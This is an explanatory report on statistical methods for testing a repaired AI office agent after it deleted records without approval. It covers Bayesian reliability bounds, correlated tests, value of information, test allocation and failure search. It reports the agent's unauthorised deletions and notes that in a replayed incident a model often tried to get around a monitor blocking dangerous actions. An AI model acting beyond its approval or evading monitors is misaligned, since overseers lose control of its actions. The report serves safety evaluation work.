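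The assessor's statements don't rule out a prior in which the new system is poor if the old one was excellent. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a prior. They suggest looking for justified knowledge that the assessor forgot to state, but warn against choosing whichever statements give the best result.

### When "no worse than before" is unjustified

Suppose for a moment that there had been no incident, and that the developer had simply issued a routine update. The company has its 3,000 clean trial deletions from the old version and the same beliefs as in the driving example. It wants 95% confidence that the updated agent deletes without approval in at most 1 deletion request in 1,000. The formula gives these requirements:

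| Belief that the update is no worse | New clean deletions needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2,380 |
| 90% | 1,500 |
| 95% | 750 |
| 99% | 0 |

Without the old record, the company would need about 1,730 new tests. (This is fewer than the 3,000 required by the rule of three because the company starts with 80% confidence in a much stricter target.) The 3,000 old tests can therefore replace all of the new ones or none, depending on a belief about the update that the old tests cannot support. At 80%, including the old tests even makes the worst case worse.

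The company needs independent grounds for that belief. Salako and colleagues recommend looking at how often similar changes to similar systems have made them less reliable. If 5 of the developer's last 50 updates made the agent worse at waiting for approval, the company could reasonably be 90% confident, but not 99%, that the new update did not.

The belief is much harder to defend after the incident, because the formula assumes an old record with no failures and the old agent's record now includes an unauthorised deletion. The company can't count the 3,000 successes and leave out the failure. Salako and colleagues also warn that a fresh assessment after a repair can be too optimistic if it ignores what the fault revealed about the original assumptions. Repairs sometimes introduce new faults, too. The driving example is little help here because it covers only a change of setting and leaves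 changes to the system itself for future work.

The old tests also used short sessions, whereas the incident happened in a long one. Results from easier conditions don't support a "no worse" argument about harder ones. Salako and colleagues describe tests that can support one, in which testers deliberately include a larger share of difficult kinds of task than the system will meet in use. If each kind of task is as difficult in the tests as in real work, the failure rate in use should be no higher than in the tests.

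Some repairs would support the belief much better. The developer could add a separate gate that refuses any deletion without a recorded approval. If the agent behaves as before, every deletion that gets past the gate would also have happened without it, so the new system's failures are a subset of the old one's. But an agent may behave differently once it is blocked. When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with a monitor that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried to get around the blocks, although its attempts were fairly simple. The argument therefore works only if the gate covers every route to a deletion.

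For now, the company has no such gate, and its only evidence that the repair worked is the developer's word. It should probably not count any of the 3,000 old deletions toward the new claim. It can still use them to design tests, since they show which conditions it has already tried.

### Agreeing on the evidence before a change

Medical regulators have a way to avoid arguing about old evidence after every update. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes when it applies to market a medical device that uses AI. The plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*,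 which reported on the December 2024 version.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. The guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new application.

The manufacturer has to commit to its validation methods before it knows how the changed device will perform, so it can't choose the tests that the new version happens to pass. The plan is of little use for repairing a fault that nobody foresaw, because the manufacturer could hardly have described the repair in advance. The office company could not have used such a plan for the present repair, but it could write one for the agent's next model upgrade, listing the tests to repeat and the results that would keep the agent suspended.

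### Tests that succeed or fail together

Even when the agent has not changed, its clean tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this with a simple model that has two unknowns: the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that one failure is immediately followed by another. The probability of *n* clean tests in a row is then:

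(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

The formula reduces to the familiar (1 − *x*)ⁿ if λ equals *x*, because a failure then doesn't change the chance that the next test fails. If λ is 1, the probability stays at 1 − *x* however many tests are run, so the whole series provides no more evidence than its first test.

Suppose the office agent fails in 1% of deletions, but its failures come in runs, so that after one failure the next deletion has a 90% chance of failing too. The agent then has a 73% chance of completing 300 deletions without a failure, compared with 5% if the tests were independent, so the 300 tests provide about as much evidence as 31 independent ones. Runs like this are plausible if the testers carry out many deletions in one session, because an agent that has lost the approval rule will probably continue without it.

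An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao consider what happens when there is only a small chance that the tests are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good system is unlikely to produce an extremely long clean run if its failure rate is not exactly zero. It then becomes relatively more likely that the tests are too easy, or that the software that checks the results may be missing failures.

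A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the assurance they provide. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a system that passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the conservative 99% upper bound on the system's failure rate is 0.000047. If the assessor gives a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. These are worst-case figures, and an assessor with good evidence that the tests are varied and the checks work could justify a much lower bound.

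Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system might be completely free of the fault, because a fault-free system would pass any number of tests. But if the company gives an 80% probability to a complete repair and 5% to the tests being positively correlated, no number of clean deletions can raise its worst-case confidence above about 94%. To reach 95%, the company would need evidence that the tests can expose the fault.

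A few early failures followed by a long run of successes show that a system's test results are not perfectly correlated and that the checks detect at least some failures. Salako and Zhao find that confidence in the system can then eventually approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed.

The office company can get some of this benefit without waiting for the repaired agent to fail. It still has the suspended version, which is known to delete records without approval, and can run that version through the same tests on a copy of the database. If the suspended version also passes every test, the tests are too easy or the checks are missing failures, so a clean result from the repaired agent is very weak evidence that it is safe.

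## Working out what a test is worth before running it

Tests that can expose a bad repair still cost money, so the office company has to decide how many are worth running. Suppose replaying the incident has raised the company's confidence in the repair from 80% to 90%. The new tests will be long sessions like the one in which the agent went wrong. The agent will delete without approval in 10% of these runs if the repair failed and in none if it worked. Assume that the runs are independent and do no harm, and that the agent cannot tell them from real work.

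The company can either restore the agent's permission to delete records or keep the restriction. Restoring permission is worth 100 if the repair worked and −2,000 if it did not, and keeping the restriction is worth 0. If the company had to decide today, with a 90% chance that the repair worked, restoring permission would have an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110, so it should keep the restriction.

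### The value of perfect information

Now suppose the company could buy an infallible test. There is a 90% chance that the test would show the repair had worked, in which case the company would restore permission and gain 100. Otherwise it would keep the restriction and gain nothing. Deciding after the test is therefore worth 90 on average, compared with 0 for deciding today. The difference of 90 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and no real test of the repair can be worth more than that to this company.

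For a decision in general, write *a* for the action, θ for the unknown facts and U(*a*, θ) for the payoff:

EVPI = E[maxₐ U(*a*, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(*a*, θ)]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts before picking the best action, while in the second they have to pick one action for all the possibilities.

*Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits this formula to the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer measured the value of information in money in 1959, and in 1961 he and Raiffa measured it as an increase in expected utility. In 1967 Ronald Howard defined it as the most a decision-maker should pay for the information. The three measures agree if the decision-maker is risk neutral, meaning that only the average payoff matters.

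Information has value only if it might change the decision. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, illustrate this with a policy to halve air pollution from transport. Their model predicts that the policy would prevent about 375 strokes a year, with a 95% interval of 120 to 800, and the decision-maker will adopt it only if it prevents more than 500. On current evidence, the decision-maker would reject the policy. Learning that the true number was 200 would gain nothing, because the decision would stay the same. Learning that it was 700 would lead the decision-maker to adopt the policy, for a gain of 200 prevented strokes above the 500 needed to justify it.

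### The value of an imperfect test

Real tests leave some doubt. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected improvement in the decision from seeing a particular set of results, *Z*, before choosing:

EVSI = E[maxₐ E(U(*a*, θ) | *Z*)] − maxₐ E[U(*a*, θ)]

For a plan of *n* runs, the office company can work this out by hand:

1. If any run fails, the company knows that the repair failed, keeps the restriction and gets 0.
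2. With probability 0.9, the repair worked and every run is clean. Restoring permission then gains 100.
3. With probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ, the repair failed but every run is clean anyway. Restoring permission then loses 2,000.
4. Restoring permission after a clean set of runs therefore has an expected value of 90 − 200 × 0.9ⁿ, counted from before the tests. If this is negative, the company should keep the restriction whatever the tests show, and they are worth nothing.

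The plan is therefore worth max(0, 90 − 200 × 0.9ⁿ). Jackson and colleagues recommend subtracting the cost of a study from its EVSI and choosing the sample size with the greatest difference, which they call the expected net benefit of sampling. If each run costs 1, the company gets these results:

| Runs | Confidence in the repair if all are clean | Value of the plan | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
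| 1 | 90.9% | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 95.0% | 0 | −7 |
| 8 | 95.4% | 4 | −4 |
| 15 | 97.8% | 49 | 34 |
| 29 | 99.5% | 81 | 52 |
| 60 | 99.98% | 90 | 30 |

The best number of runs is 29. The 29th run adds 1.05 to the value of the plan, slightly more than it costs, and the 30th adds only 0.94. A company that insisted on 60 runs would be more certain but would waste about 22 units.

Twenty-nine runs are far fewer than the rule of three requires for a strict limit. They are enough here because the company has assumed the agent fails either in 10% of runs or never. If the repair may have only partly worked, the company should include that possibility in the calculation.

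Most real decisions involve too many unknowns for a formula this short. Jackson and colleagues describe a simulation method. An analyst draws thousands of possible sets of facts from the prior and, for each one, simulates the test results and records the payoff of every action. A regression of the payoffs on the results then estimates what each action would be worth after any given result. To value the test, the analyst picks the best action for each simulated result, averages the estimated payoffs, and subtracts the payoff of the best action without testing. The same method can estimate the value of learning a single unknown exactly, which shows more directly than a tornado graph which doubt is worth resolving.

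### Learning a lot and changing nothing

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a different way to judge an experiment: by how much uncertainty it should remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a claim has probability *p*, its entropy in bits is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit at even odds, 0.469 bits at 90% confidence in the repair, and zero when the answer is certain. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) defines expected information gain as the expected fall in entropy from prior to posterior. Equivalently, it is the entropy of the test result minus the average entropy the result would have if the truth were known. A test whose result is unpredictable only because of noise is therefore expected to provide no information.

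This definition doesn't include payoffs. Murphy (2026) shows in *Model Discovery Agent* that expected information gain is the value of information for one special decision, in which the decision-maker must state a probability for each hypothesis and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Any change in belief can improve that score. The office company has only two options, so a change in its beliefs may not change what it does.

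Seven runs would remove, on average, 42% of the company's uncertainty about the repair, but they are worth nothing to the company. A code review that has a 42% chance of settling the question for certain, and otherwise reveals nothing, has the same expected information gain but is worth 42% of 90, or about 38.

A test can gain even more information and still have no value. Suppose two bugs could have caused the incident, the company thinks them equally likely, and the developer's repair removes both. A test that identified which bug caused the incident would gain one bit, more than twice what the company could gain by learning for certain whether the repair worked. But the result would not affect the company's decision about whether to restore permission. If the repair removed only one of the bugs, the same test would matter a great deal. Murphy similarly points out that if two scientific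 models make the same predictions for every case of interest, there is no need to find out which is true.

Information gain is still useful when nobody knows yet which decisions the results will inform, or when payoffs are too hard to estimate. Murphy's system chose chemistry experiments by how much the candidate models' predictions differed, which approximates information gain. After 15 observations, its prediction error was 31% of the error from randomly chosen experiments under one model-fitting method, and 13% under another. A company that has just had an incident usually knows which decision it faces, so it has less reason to settle for information gain.

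### Information per unit of cost

Dividing expected information gain by cost seems to make the measure practical. *Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this to score experiments that language models propose, and gives a design zero if its cost exceeds the budget. The cost is 1 unit for set-up, plus 0.6 for each component the experiment removes and 0.35 for each repetition. If a proposal leaves details open, its score is an average over the designs it allows.

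Proposals that gave only the name of an action achieved 13% of the best score possible within the budget. Complete designs, which included what to change and how many times to repeat it, achieved 76% for one family of models and 57% for another. The scoring software used only the action's name in the first condition, so the gap mainly shows how much an experiment's value depends on its details. A proposal such as "Test deletions in long sessions" is also too vague for anyone to calculate its value.

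Arxidin and colleagues also asked 18 people with research experience to compare candidate experiments in 60 scenarios. The measure's rankings had an average correlation of 0.733 with theirs. This is fairly strong agreement, but only with people's judgement of the proposals, since nobody ran the experiments.

The ratio of information to cost is a poor guide for the office company. Each run costs the same and gains less information than the one before, so the ratio is highest for a plan of one run, which is worth nothing. Value per unit of cost is a better measure, but it is highest at 18 runs, and stopping there would leave the company about 10 units worse off than running 29. A ratio makes sense when many small plans compete for a fixed budget. To choose the size of a single plan, the company should maximize value minus cost.

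### Why the first seven runs are worthless

The company should restore permission only if its confidence in the repair exceeds 2,000/2,100, or 95.2%. Seven clean runs would raise that confidence from 90% to just under 95%, so the company would keep the restriction whether or not a run failed. A plan is worth something only if it has more than a 55% chance of exposing a failed repair. Seven runs have a 52% chance and eight have 57%.

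In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero (as restated in Chade and Schlee, 2001, *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*). Since free information can't make a decision worse, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range, unless it is useless in any amount. Whitmeyer (2024) gives the intuition in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. If there are only a few possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, and information that leaves the decision-maker inside the same range is worthless.

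The demand for information can therefore drop suddenly as its price rises. The office company should buy 18 runs at 3.3 units each, but none at 3.4. Running a few tests as a compromise would be the worst choice, because the company would pay for tests that cannot affect what it does.

The theorem does not apply to every small test. One of its conditions is that the best response to each result changes only gradually as the amount of information increases from zero. Chade and Schlee give an example in which one result is possible in only one state of the world, so seeing it proves that state is the true one, however rarely it occurs. An unauthorised deletion is such a result, because it can happen only if the repair has failed. If the company were 97% confident in the repair, it would restore permission today, and a single failed run would reverse that decision. One run would have only a 0.3%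 chance of preventing a loss of 2,000, so it would be worth 6. At 90% confidence, the company would keep the restriction anyway, so a failed run would not change its decision.

Payoffs can make the same difference. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a property of the tests alone that makes a little information worthless for every decision-maker. Without that property, a little information is valuable for some payoffs. If the company's loss were 500 instead of 2,000, it would restore permission today and a single run would be worth 5, so the company's runs lack the property.

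The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far beliefs should move, which includes the fall in entropy as a special case. For the most useful test of each size, the value of information then shows no increasing returns, and even a small amount is worth something. A small amount is almost always worthless if one considers the least useful test of each size instead. The code review and the seven runs differ in this way. A company that can do only a little testing should therefore look for a test that might settle the question outright, even if it probably won't.

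The company also cannot assume that returns always diminish with more runs. For the office agent, the eighth run adds about 4 to the value of the plan and the ninth almost 9, and returns diminish from the tenth run on. But Chade and Schlee construct a decision in which every additional observation is worth more than the last.

### How much depends on the prior

The company's 90% is a judgement, so it should repeat the calculation with other figures:

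| Prior confidence in the repair | Best choice without tests | Value of perfect information | Largest worthless plan | Best number of runs | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Restrict | 50 | 28 runs | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Restrict | 80 | 15 runs | 36 | 35 |
| 90% | Restrict | 90 | 7 runs | 29 | 52 |
| 95% | Restrict | 95 | None | 22 | 63 |
| 97% | Restore | 60 | None | 18 | 33 |
| 99% | Restore | 20 | None | 7 | 3 |

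Testing is most valuable when the probability that the repair worked is near 95%, because the decision is then finely balanced. Below about 53%, no number of runs is worthwhile, because the repair probably failed and the company would need many clean runs in a row to believe otherwise. It should keep the restriction and ask for a better repair. Above 99.5%, it should restore permission without further tests.

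The payoffs matter too, though the best number of runs is not very sensitive to the loss. Raising the loss from 2,000 to 10,000 would increase the best number only from 29 to 44, because each clean run reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion. The largest number of runs that would still be worthless would roughly triple, from seven to 22.

The benefit depends on how long the company will use this version of the agent. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect. Here, the equivalent is the number of deletion requests before the next update. If the developer replaces this version in half the expected time, both payoffs halve. The best plan is then 22 runs, and its net value falls from 52 to 13.

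Changing one assumption without adjusting those that depend on it can be misleading. Suppose a failed repair would cause unauthorised deletions in only 1% of runs. With the loss still at 2,000, the first 79 runs would be worthless and no plan would be worth its cost, so the company should keep the restriction. However, an agent that fails a tenth as often should do roughly a tenth of the harm. If the loss is reduced to 200, restoring permission immediately has an expected value of 70, and the first run is worth only 0.2. Adjusting the loss therefore changes the advice from "restrict without testing" to "restore without testing".

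All these figures assume risk neutrality, which is the wrong assumption for a company that one large loss could ruin. Without it, measures of value can conflict. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example in which two departments share the same attitude to risk and each can buy information about its own decision. For some levels of risk tolerance, the first department's information ranks higher by expected utility, but the second's ranks higher by the most the department would pay for it. A cautious company comparing tests for several agents should therefore ask each department for the most it would pay. Under some common assumptions about risk, a department can calculate that price without knowing the rest of the company's decisions.

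### When people disagree about the prior

Suppose the developer is 97% confident in the repair and the company's security officer is 80% confident. Today, the developer would restore permission and the officer would not. But both think testing is worthwhile; the developer prefers 18 runs and the officer prefers 36. If they settle on 28, each expects to lose only about 4 units compared with their preferred plan.

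The results would also settle the argument. After 28 clean runs, the officer would be 98.7% confident and the developer 99.8%, so both would restore permission. After any failure, both would keep the restriction. People who disagree about a repair should therefore check whether they agree on a plan before they argue about the prior. They should also write down in advance what they will do after each result.

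A stricter approach is to judge every plan by the least favourable prior that anyone reasonable holds. Whitmeyer analyses this rule, which economists call max-min, and finds no increasing returns even when the information is chosen to be as useful as possible. For the office company, the rule means using the officer's 80% and running 36 tests. Its weakness is that the most pessimistic person can block every plan. If a third colleague is only 50% confident, no plan is worth its cost, and the agent stays restricted and untested. The company should therefore ask for reasons before including a prior in the range, as it would for the assumptions behind conservative Bayesian inference.

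If the favourite plans differ widely, or one person wants no tests at all, the company may do better to look for evidence about the prior, such as the developer's record on similar repairs. Checking that record may cost less than running more tests.

### When a representative sample leads to worse decisions

*When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) shows that making a small test a miniature of the agent's real work can be a mistake. The paper models a new treatment, such as a teaching method, that goes through a small randomised trial, then a larger one, and then adoption. The treatment advances from each trial only if that trial finds a statistically significant benefit. The researcher chooses whom to recruit for the first trial, and wants to maximise the expected improvement in the whole population.

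If the first trial's budget is large enough, the best sample is close to representative of the population. Any other mix of groups can give the wrong answer however many people take part, because a treatment may help the people in the sample but harm the population on average. When the budget is small enough, it is best to recruit from a single group, because random noise dominates the result and spreading the sample across groups weakens any signal.

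Li and colleagues derive an index for choosing the group. For a wide class of priors, and assuming that the larger trial is representative and that the treatment is not expected to do harm on average, the index is proportional to:

(*w* × expected effect in the group + covariance with the population's effect) / √(cost per person)

The weight *w* is positive. The covariance measures how well the effect in the group predicts the effect in the population. Suppose one group makes up 70% of the population and another makes up 30%. The researcher expects no average effect in either group, and the two effects have equal variance and a correlation of 0.2. The covariances are then 0.76 and 0.44 times that variance, so the smaller group is the better choice only if recruiting from it costs less than about a third as much per person. If the effects are almost perfectly correlated and the expected effects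 are equal, the researcher should recruit whoever is cheapest.

Li and colleagues' proof depends on a significance test, which they do not argue is the best way to decide. Their mathematics does not carry over directly to the office company, which is looking for a rare failure, but the company's own calculation leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose that only one deletion request in five comes in a long session and a failed repair shows up only in long sessions. A run chosen to represent ordinary deletion requests would then expose a failed repair 2% of the time instead of 10%. The first 39 representative runs would be worthless, and at 1 unit each, no number of them would be worth the cost. Twenty-nine long sessions would still have a net value of 52.

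This advantage depends on whether the company is right about where the fault would appear. If the repair failed but the fault appears only in short sessions, all 29 long sessions will be clean, and the company will restore permission to an agent that still deletes records without approval.

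## Dividing a fixed number of tests among kinds of task

Besides deletions, the office company has to vouch for the agent's lookups, edits and payments, because the repair may have changed those too. Suppose it can pay for 1,000 tests in total. The best way to divide them depends on whether the company wants to estimate how much harm the agent will do or to find as many serious failures as it can.

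### Drawing the regions

Testers choose a region before they run a test, so its boundaries have to depend on features they can see in advance. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) describes airline-booking tasks by 17 features, including whether a task involves a payment, an irreversible action or a policy constraint. All 17 come from the task's description. If testers drew the boundaries after seeing the results, they could always draw one around the failures and declare the rest of the agent's work safe.

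The failure rate should be roughly constant within a region. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show in *CUBICS* how a region that is too broad can mislead. They tested software that detects people in images from car cameras. It detected 65% of people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 cases barely affected the overall figure, which combined about 24,650 cases.

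The same could happen with the office agent's deletions. In the earlier example, a failed repair showed up only in long sessions, so the failure rate was 10% there but 2% across all deletion requests. If the company treated all deletions as a single region, it would underestimate the risk in long sessions by a factor of five and wouldn't learn that banning deletions there could avoid these failures.

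Regions can also be too narrow, because each new feature multiplies their number. Dividing the agent's four kinds of action by two session lengths, three approval timings and five types of record would give 120 regions, with about eight tests each. Eight tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate. Herd and colleagues' data included a single truck in fog at night, which the software missed. The raw detection rate was 0%, while their Bayesian method gave 33% and marked most of that estimate as uncertain. One case is too little evidence for either method to estimate the detection rate reliably.

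A reasonable rule is to split a region only if the company would treat the two parts differently and there is some reason to expect their failure rates to differ. For deletions, session length meets both conditions, but the type of record probably doesn't.

Testers also need to assign each result to the right region. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog at dawn, even a small share of mislabeled results visibly inflated the estimate for fog, because there were so few real fog results to offset them. The office company should therefore log whether compaction occurred in each test instead of guessing from the session's length.

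Even a careful list of regions leaves out conditions that nobody thought of, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate does not account for them. The company should keep some tests for tasks drawn at random from the agent's logs, including any that fit no region. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a method, taken from ecologists' work on undiscovered species, for judging how much such tests have yet to reveal. Testers sort the behaviour in each test into kinds and count the kinds they have seen exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of tests gives the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next test will show a new kind. If 100 random tasks produce six kinds of behaviour that each occur only once, the estimate is 6%.

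Reserving 100 of the 1,000 tests for this purpose would widen the margin of error on the harm estimate by only about 5%. For simplicity, the calculations below divide all 1,000 among the four regions.

### Neyman allocation

The obvious plan is to follow traffic, with 700 lookups, 250 edits, 45 payments and 5 deletions. Testers would then calculate the expected harm per task as before, with the failure rates they observe in place of the company's guesses. The variance of this estimate, which measures how far it is likely to be from the truth, is:

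Variance = sum over regions of (exposure × severity × standard deviation)² / number of tests

The standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies from test to test. For a test that fails with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 0.10 for a failure rate of 1%.

Write *W* for the product in brackets. A region with *n* tests contributes *W*²/*n* to the variance, and one more test there would reduce the variance by *W*²/[*n*(*n* + 1)]. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that the best possible plan is to keep giving the next test to the region where it reduces the variance most. With a large budget, this continues until an extra test would be about equally useful everywhere, which happens when *W*/*n* is the same in every region. The number of tests in a region should therefore be proportional to *W*:

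Number of tests ∝ exposure × severity × standard deviation

This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. His version has no severity term, but the company needs one because it is estimating harm and not just counting failures. With the expected failure rates from the company's original table as planning guesses, the plan is:

| Region | Exposure × severity | Standard deviation | Product (*W*) | Neyman plan | Following traffic |
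|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.098 | 84 | 700 |
| Reversible edits | 2.5 | 0.099 | 0.249 | 214 | 250 |
| Payments | 4.5 | 0.071 | 0.317 | 273 | 45 |
| Irreversible deletions | 5.0 | 0.099 | 0.497 | 428 | 5 |

The Neyman plan reduces the variance about 39-fold compared with dividing the tests in proportion to traffic. The standard error (the typical size of the mistake) falls from 0.23 units of harm per task to 0.04. The expected harm is only 0.11 units, so the typical error when dividing by traffic is about twice the quantity being measured. A company that divided its tests this way would need about 38,500 of them to match the Neyman plan's precision.

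Most of this gain comes from not dividing the tests in proportion to traffic. Giving each region 250 tests would reduce the variance 31-fold. The gain is unusually large because the severities differ by a factor of 1,000. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found smaller gains from dividing test questions among groups. The squared error was about 91% of that of simple random sampling with either equal or proportional division, and 84% with an approximate Neyman plan.

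The Neyman plan can provide much stronger evidence about deletions than the traffic plan. If all five deletions in the traffic plan are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45%, and an agent that deletes without approval 5% of the time would still pass all five tests 77% of the time. If all 428 deletions in the Neyman plan are clean, the upper bound is 0.7%, and an agent with a failure rate of 1% would have only a 1.4% chance of passing. At these upper bounds, deletions would cause 2.25 units of harm per task under the traffic plan and 0.035 under the Neyman plan.

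In exchange, the standard error of the lookup failure rate rises from about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, which hardly matters because each failed lookup does so little harm. Even 428 deletions without a failure are far too few to show that deletions fail at most 1 time in 1,000. That would take 3,000 deletions without a failure, so no division of 1,000 tests can show it.

Tests may also differ in cost. Morikawa and colleagues show that the number of tests for each kind of task should then be proportional to *W* divided by the square root of the cost of one test. If a deletion test cost four times as much as any other because testers had to restore the database each time, a budget of 1,000 units would pay for about 150 deletions, 191 payments, 150 edits and 59 lookups.

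### Planning guesses and small pilots

The company has to guess the failure rates to make this plan, but even fairly bad guesses raise the variance only moderately. If the true failure rate for deletions is 0.1% instead of 1%, the variance is about 23% higher than under the ideal plan for that rate, and if it is 5%, about 15% higher. A company with no idea of the failure rates could assume they are all equal and divide the tests in proportion to exposure times severity. That would give 55 lookups, 197 edits, 354 payments and 394 deletions. If the guesses in the table are right, this plan's variance is only 4% higher than the Neyman plan's.

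Running a small pilot to estimate failure rates can go badly wrong when failures are rare. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes using one to estimate each standard deviation and then dividing the remaining tests by Neyman's rule. If the office company ran ten pilot tests in each region, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures in deletions. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign deletions, the most dangerous region, no further tests. The pilot would have a 64% chance of finding no failures in any region, in which case the rule couldn't divide the remaining tests.

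Morikawa and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Equal division had a squared error 1.4 to 1.5 times that of the ideal plan. The squared error was 4 to 38 times the ideal for a two-stage plan based on a small pilot, and 5 to 79 times for a plan that kept updating its estimates and choosing the largest apparent gain. Their method, which allows for uncertainty about each standard deviation, stayed within about 15% of the ideal. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier proof that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than equal division.

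The company should therefore treat a pilot with no failures as weak evidence of a low failure rate, not as proof that the rate is zero. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of tests for each group, because a plan that minimises the error of a single average may assign too few tests to groups that matter for other reasons.

### New tasks or repeated runs

The company also has to decide whether its 428 deletion tests should be 428 different tasks or a few tasks run many times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of error in an average success rate. One is the noise between runs of the same task, and the other is the difference between tasks. With *M* tasks, each run *N* times, the variance of the average is:

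(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *N*) / *M*

Repeating a task more times reduces only the noise in the results for that task. Even if testers knew the agent's exact failure rate on every task they ran, they would still be uncertain about tasks they had not run.

Suppose that the agent fails half the time on 2% of deletion tasks and never fails on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 1%. Running 43 tasks ten times each takes 430 tests, but the resulting estimate of the failure rate has more than five times the variance of one from 428 different tasks run once each. The 430 tests provide about as much information as running 79 different tasks once each. There is also a 42% chance that the agent can't fail any of the 43 tasks, in which case it will pass every test. To estimate a failure rate, the company should run new tasks wherever it can. Repeats are useful for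 measuring how reliably the agent handles one particular task, such as the request that led to the incident.

### Searching for failures with Thompson sampling

A company that wants to find failures can learn from each result where to look next. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple way to do this. It balances returning to tasks that have failed against trying tasks that nobody has tested much. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's version, each task has an impact score, and the procedure is as follows:

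1. Start with a belief about each task's failure probability. A Beta(1, 1) distribution treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. For each task, draw one failure probability at random from the current belief.
3. Multiply each draw by the task's impact score, and run the task with the highest product.
4. Update the belief about that task by adding 1 to the first number in brackets if it failed and 1 to the second if it didn't.
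5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

For example, a deletion task with an impact score of 5 and ten clean runs has a Beta(1, 11) distribution, with an average of 8%. A payment task with a score of 4 and one failure in three runs has a Beta(2, 3) distribution, with an average of 40%. The payment task will usually have the higher product, but sometimes the deletion task will get another run because its draw is high and the payment task's is low. The distributions narrow as results accumulate, so the procedure gradually explores less.

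Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also tried a version that uses the 17 task features. After each run, a statistical model predicts every task's failure probability from its features, and the prediction counts as much as two extra runs of that task. This gives testers a rough estimate for tasks they have never run.

They compared these methods on 824 recorded trials of 70 airline tasks. An irreversible action had an impact score of 5, a change involving payment or confirmation had 4, any other change had 3, and a read-only task had 1. No method ran new trials. Each chose which task to "run" next and received one of its recorded results, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise 30 times with the results in a different order. They measured each method against an oracle that knew all the results in advance and picked the worst. The percentages below are shares of the impact-weighted failures that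 the oracle found:

| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform testing | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Observed failure rate only | 67% | 76% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Simple risk ranking | 82% | 81% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86% | 80% | 90% | 99.7% |

The simple risk ranking multiplies each task's impact score by its observed failure rate and runs the task with the highest result, except in one trial in ten, when it picks a task at random. At 50 trials, it accounts for most of the improvement over uniform testing. At 100 trials, it was slightly ahead of Thompson sampling, but not by a statistically significant margin. Thompson sampling was clearly ahead at 300 trials, and by 700 there was almost nothing left to find. A company with a small budget could start with the simple ranking and lose little.

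The study covers one domain and an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its impact scores were set by hand, and an irreversible action counts only five times as much as a lookup, compared with 1,000 times for the office agent. With a different scale, the methods would run different tasks.

Failures were also common in the paper's trials. Its cost figures imply that about 43% failed under uniform testing. If only 1% of the office agent's deletions fail, 50 deletion tests have a 61% chance of finding no failures. Thompson sampling could then learn only from severities, features and runs without failures, so its advantage would probably be smaller.

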